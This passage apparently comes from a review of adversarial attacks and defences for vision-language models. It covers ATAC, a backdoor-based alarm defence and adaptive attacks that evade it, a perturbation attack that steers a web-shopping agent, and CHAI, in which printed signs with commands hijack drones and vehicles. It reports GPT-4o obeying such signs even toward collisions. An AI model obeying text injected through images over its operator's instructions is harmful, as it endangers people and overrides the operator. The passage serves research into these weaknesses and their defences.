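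Su and Balogh traced the anomaly to the attack. Untargeted PGD uses the correct label to push the embedding away from the correct class, and the drifts reveal that direction. The defence in effect recovers the label from the perturbation, much as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had done. Further tests on six datasets supported this explanation. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.7% when they increased the budget to 127.5/255. It fell to 54.1% when the attack stopped at the first error, and to 35.4% when the attack targeted a particular wrong class.

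They then attacked the whole defence in two ways, averaging gradients with EOT. The first attack tried to keep the drifts from triggering the correction, and reduced average accuracy on another selection of six datasets from 76.7% to 24.3%. The second triggered the correction but made it point the wrong way, which reduced accuracy to 7.2%. A similar attack on TTC, a rival defence that adds a counter-perturbation to each image, reduced its accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

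Su and Balogh call the remaining robustness "nontrivial" and count the attacker's extra computing time as a benefit, but 0.65 seconds per image would deter few attackers. Their comparison with adversarial fine-tuning also favours ATAC, because the 5.4% they list for FARE on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 comes from a smaller encoder trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues' larger encoder kept 34.6% under a stronger attack.

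### "Backdoor as Probe"

A backdoor is normally a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network, so that a secret trigger produces an output of his choice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, plant one on the defender's side and use it as an alarm. They measure how PGD shifts the activations of one of CLIP's layers on average, and keep the part of the shift that lies in directions clean images hardly use. This gives a trigger direction t. They then choose an output direction y that clean images also hardly use and edit the layer's weight matrix W:

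W′ = W + y·tᵀ / ‖t‖²

If the layer's input contains t, its output now also contains y. With their settings, ‖t‖ is 5 and ‖y‖ is 40, so the edit multiplies any activation along t by 40/5 = 8. An activation of 0.25 along t adds 2.0 to the response along y. The defence flags an image when this response reaches 1.93. It then perturbs the image by at most 4/255, taking two gradient steps away from the current embedding and one towards the activations typical of clean images, and classifies the result.

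Against ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255, the defence raised CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 63.6% to 61.1%. On two of the datasets, accuracy was again higher under attack than on clean images. At 4/255, replacing PGD with 50 steps of targeted APGD lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 35.3% on the general object datasets and from 22.4% to 8.2% on the scene datasets. The defence improved LLaVA's captions only slightly. On a scale where the undefended model's captions of clean images score 100, it raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 against one attack at 16/255 and from 19.1 to 23.6 against another.

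Like earlier attacks on detectors, Wang and colleagues' own adaptive attack maximises the edited model's classification loss minus a penalty for any alarm response above 1.93, where β is the penalty's weight. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 39.6% with β = 0 to 27.2% with β = 0.1. It was 34.7% with β = 1, because the attack then put too much weight on avoiding the alarm.

The 27.2% is still a loose upper bound. The attack's loss does not pass through the repair step, so the attack does not optimize for perturbations that would survive it. That step uses the sign of a gradient, which hinders backpropagation, but BPDA can work around this. The attack also took only ten steps, at a quarter of the budget that Schlarmann and colleagues used for FARE. A stronger test would attack the alarm and the repair together, for hundreds of steps and with more than three values of β.

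### When the output is an action

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested a web-shopping agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent saw a screenshot of a page with five products and had to pick the one the user had asked for. The attacker could alter only the photograph of one wrong product and succeeded if the agent chose that product. Because the agent answered with a single digit, the attacker could raise the logit of the wrong product's digit, as in a targeted attack on a five-class classifier.

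The budget needed more thought. Shops shrink and compress the photographs they receive, which removes faint perturbations, so the study allowed changes of up to 64/255. These are visible, but two annotators identified the altered products at least as accurately as the originals, and the correct choice therefore stayed the same. The defences gave these accuracies on 60 pages:

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
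|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The last figure is high, but it comes from a short attack that took 60 steps and averaged over only two random draws in each. Lee and Kim used 20 when they re-tested diffusion purifiers for classifiers.

Purifiers can also make it harder for an agent to read text in images. Earlier purifiers shrank each image to 256 × 256 pixels, which suited classifiers. On unattacked photographs containing text, this lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points when the same purifier processed the full-size image in tiles. Attackers can exploit the agent's dependence on small details. Perturbations confined to the letter strokes succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for perturbations confined to an equal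 area without text.

### Printed commands

A vision-language model that can read text in a scene may also follow it as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with short commands in front of drones and vehicles controlled by these models. The attacker cannot touch the vehicle or see the model's weights, but can query the model and knows the instructions its operator gave it. The attack has no perturbation budget, and anyone nearby can read the sign.

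The attack uses a language model to compile a dictionary of likely commands. It then samples combinations of wording, colour, size and position, focusing on those that work, to find one sign that succeeds on many images. Both the words and the design matter. In a task where a drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing, the best words succeeded against GPT-4o 25.5% of the time in plain black and white and 72.8% of the time in optimised colours. Poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded only 6.3% of the time.

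Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on images that they had not used to design them. DriveLM is a driving system that questions the model about the road before choosing a manoeuvre, and CloudTrack directs a drone to follow a described object. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen output:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
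|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

They also tested printed signs with a small robotic vehicle while another robot blocked its path. GPT-4o wrongly directed the vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with one beside it. One of its explanations included a warning that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, followed by the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a reason to think that moving was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM. These were general-purpose models from 2024 that nobody had trained to ignore such signs, so the success rates do not apply to newer models or to cars on sale.

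Unlike the earlier patch attacks, which made a network misread the scene, this attack depends on the model reading the sign correctly, so an ℓ∞ test cannot detect the weakness. FARE keeps a perturbed image's embedding close to that of the clean image, but here the clean image itself contains the command, so even a perfectly robust encoder would pass it to the language model.

Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that detect commands in images or outputs, training that teaches the model to ignore them, and provable patch defences. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* also lists authentication of written instructions. None of these is simple for a car, which must still obey a temporary "road closed" sign and a police officer's handwritten board. A defence that masked all text would hide those too. To test a driving model for this failure, an evaluator has to specify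 which signs it should obey in each scene and count how often it obeys the others.
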